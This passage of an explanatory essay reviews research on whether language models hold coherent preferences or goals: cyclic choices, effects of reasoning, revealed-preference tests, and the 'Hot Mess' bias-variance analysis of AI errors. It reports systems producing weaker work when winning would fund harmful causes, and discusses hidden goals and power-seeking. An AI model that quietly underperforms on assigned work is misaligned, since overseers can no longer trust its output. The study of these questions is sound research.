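| A over B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the original order, the system tends to choose in a cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the reversed order, it has the opposite cycle. The averages rank A first, B second and C third, but the system doesn't follow that ranking in either order.

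Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers from both orders of the options, which may partly explain their low rate of cycles. It is hard to tell how much, because their outcomes differed far more from each other than the seven kinds of wrongdoing did, and choosing by position matters less when one option is clearly better. Wasson and colleagues also ran all five systems without reasoning, which may have lowered the scores.

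### Does reasoning reveal preferences or replace them?

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of language models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often. A small Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on came close to maximizing expected money. For example, such a model would choose a 10 percent chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5. Prospect theory describes people much better than it describes this model, which showed little probability distortion or loss aversion.

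But it was not a perfect maximizer. It nearly always preferred known odds to unknown ones, and Elga and Gustafsson argue that this preference leads an agent to give something up and get nothing in return. When Tak and colleagues instructed it to feel fear, it stopped gambling, however favourable the odds.

The system may improve because it has stable preferences and needs time to apply them. Or it may do the arithmetic and follow a rule it learned from textbooks, which a different instruction can displace. The fear experiment fits the second explanation better, since one sentence in the prompt replaced the rule. But people also gamble less when they are afraid, and we don't usually conclude that they have no preferences.

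The economist Isaiah Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that representation theorems let researchers check a system's rationality from its own answers, without knowing which answers are right. Andrews thinks developers could use such tests in training. In one test, researchers give the system a budget and a list of prices, see what it buys, and repeat this with other prices. A standard index then measures how far they would have to shrink the budgets before the contradictions in its choices disappear. The imaginary shopper who made Ann and Ben's combined purchases scores 21/24 = 0.875, because the rejected fruit cost $21 out of a budget of $24. GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average in a 2023 experiment that Andrews reviews. Andrews warns that the choices involved only two goods and few budgets, so the model had few chances to fail.

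However, the same review also covers work in which researchers constructed money pumps and Dutch books that exploit inconsistent answers from language models, and found contradictory forecasts even in systems that reason at length. Anyone can put thousands of questions to a public AI system at little expense, so its inconsistencies are easier to find than a person's. This is relevant to Bales's doubt that adversaries would often know enough to exploit an inconsistency. Whoever had let the system manage their money would bear the loss. The system would change only if its developers noticed and retrained it, so at present the pressure towards coherence that Grace describes acts mainly through developers.

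Andrews proposes to increase that pressure by adding a training penalty that is zero whenever some utility function fits a system's choices. Andrews says this would not make a system good, because a perfectly coherent agent can have terrible goals. Andrews also recommends testing a system in one role at a time, such as a weather forecaster or an investor, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles ought to agree. If they need not, a language model might contain many coherent agents without being one. Andrews notes that some axioms, such as continuity, rule nothing out when the list of options is finite. A finite set of choices therefore cannot test continuity, the axiom at which Bales thought the coherence argument fails.

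### From statements to work

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models by making them carry out the tasks they chose, since we learn more from what someone does than from what they say they would do. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, such as putting 20 or 40 words in alphabetical order. In others, it chose which of two questions to answer or which of two professional tasks to begin.

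More capable systems had fewer circular preferences among questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Much of the trend may come from weak systems that choose options by their position. When Wang and colleagues left out the systems that did this most, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank-order correlation weakened to −0.43, which could be due to chance in a sample of 14. For the professional tasks it weakened to −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 systems, because a system that contradicts itself is incoherent whatever the cause. Those results are better for judging how consistently a system will behave, but the weaker correlations are more informative about whether capability brings more consistent preferences about the tasks themselves.

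The preferences that Wang and colleagues found are odd. Systems were more likely to choose the short version of a task when it was tedious than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They liked questions that invited abstract reflection and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers doubt that developers trained for all of this, since customers want AI to do tedious work. The results support Turner's view that training can leave a system with tendencies that differ from what it was rewarded for. They give less support to forecasts that AI systems will seek power. A system that avoids sorting long lists need not care whether anyone sorts them, so even a perfectly consistent preference of this kind gives it no reason to protect its power supply.

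Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a system works harder for results it says it prefers. They first repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with seven language models. The fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of choices that had not been used in the fitting. Then they asked each system to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it what outcome a sponsor would fund if its entry won. The system had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

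The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The quality of the systems' writing did vary under other conditions. Entries written after Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to do good work won 76.8 percent of the time. Entries whose victory would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries written with no sponsor.

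An expected-utility maximizer that cared about these outcomes and believed the offer would have tried harder for the outcomes it preferred. Perhaps the systems did not believe the offer, but disbelief cannot be the whole explanation, because they responded to the harmful causes, which were presented in the same kind of story. Training may also have taught them to work equally well for any acceptable purpose, as we expect of a professional translator. In that case, the ranking might still guide choices that the experiment did not offer. Mazeika and colleagues had found some sign of this. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest systems named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. But naming a painting only states a preference, and Zhou and Ackerman found no effect where the preference would have had to change how well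 a system worked.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Another way to look for goals is to study a system's mistakes. The mistakes should all be in the same direction if the system is pursuing the wrong goal, and in many directions if it is confused.

Suppose we repeatedly ask three systems to estimate the weight of a parcel that weighs 100 grams. The first always says 110. The second says 90 half the time and 110 the other half. The third alternates between 100 and 120. Statisticians split the average squared error into two parts:

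error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the truth, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. The first system has an error of 100, all from bias. The second also has an error of 100, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all from variance. The third has an average answer of 110, so its bias² is 100. Its variance is also 100, which brings its error to 200.

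In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first system, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and most results use at least 30 attempts per question.

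Errors were less consistent on questions that made a system reason longer, partly because such questions are harder. But Hägele and colleagues also divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts had a much higher share of variance but were about as accurate, so difficulty cannot explain the whole effect. Long reasoning does not necessarily cause the inconsistency, since an attempt may run long because the reasoning has already gone wrong. In fact, allowing a system more reasoning slightly reduced the share of variance for every system except Sonnet 4. This agrees with the finding that switching reasoning on usually makes stated preferences more consistent.

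Size had mixed effects on how consistent errors were. In the Qwen3 family, larger systems made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as scattered as those of smaller systems, or more so, though this trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it.

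Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging several attempts would reduce such failures, because it lowers the variance without changing the bias. If bias² is 4 and variance is 16, averaging four attempts reduces the variance to 4, and variance's share of the total error falls from 0.8 to 0.5. But a system that acts in the world often cannot undo its first attempt, so it cannot average that attempt with others.

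Critics soon objected to the inference. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, but that does not show that it would fail to pursue a harmful goal. Variance can also make up a larger share of error when variance itself falls or stays the same. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 3, variance's share rises from 0.5 to 0.75. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion underdetermined. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the measurements but contends that the single figure mixes failures with different causes and remedies.

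The measure also requires a known target, such as the right answer to an exam question, and nobody has one for a system's goals. A strong chess player may open differently in every game and win them all, and so look inconsistent if we record the moves but perfectly consistent if we record the results. For open-ended questions about safety, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the meaning of the answers varied, which is closer to recording the moves. A system that consistently pursued a hidden goal would show up as biased, but only on tasks where the goal led to a different result from the one its developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues share part of this concern, since they expect that if developers train a system on a badly chosen objective, the bias from that mistake will dominate as the system's other errors shrink.

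The leading systems in the study date from 2025. Newer systems can often complete the much longer tasks that Levine describes. Uncorrected mistakes would accumulate and ruin most such tasks, so these systems must have become better at noticing and correcting them. This improvement doesn't show which goals they pursue, but it gives less reason to expect that errors on long tasks will keep systems from pursuing goals at all.

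### Fixed goals or reactions to context?

Zhou and Ackerman found that systems wrote worse entries than usual when winning would fund something harmful, even after excluding the cases where systems refused to write anything. Of the behaviours in these experiments, this looks most like the pursuit of a goal. The difference was largest for grant proposals, which won only 29.9 percent of the time.

A fixed utility function could explain the weaker work if the systems expected the causes to do harm and wrote badly to prevent it. But a system that adjusts its work to get the results it prefers should also have written better for outcomes it ranked highly, and none did so reliably. The weaker work could instead come from a learned reluctance triggered by certain task descriptions, which is close to what shard theory would predict. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained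 the systems to avoid, which makes this explanation more plausible.

A disposition that depends on context seems the better description so far. It also fits the moral rankings that changed with the order of the options, and the system that stopped gambling when it was told to feel fear. Zhou and Ackerman did not test whether a system would pursue the same result by other means, as Maria did when she took up running. But unless someone says in advance which contexts will produce the behaviour, this description may explain no more than a utility function fitted after the fact.

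Researchers could separate the two explanations by credibly telling a system that the sponsor will fund the harmful cause whoever wins. A system that wrote badly only to stop the funding would then have no reason to do so, while one that had learned a reluctance to do that kind of work would still write badly.
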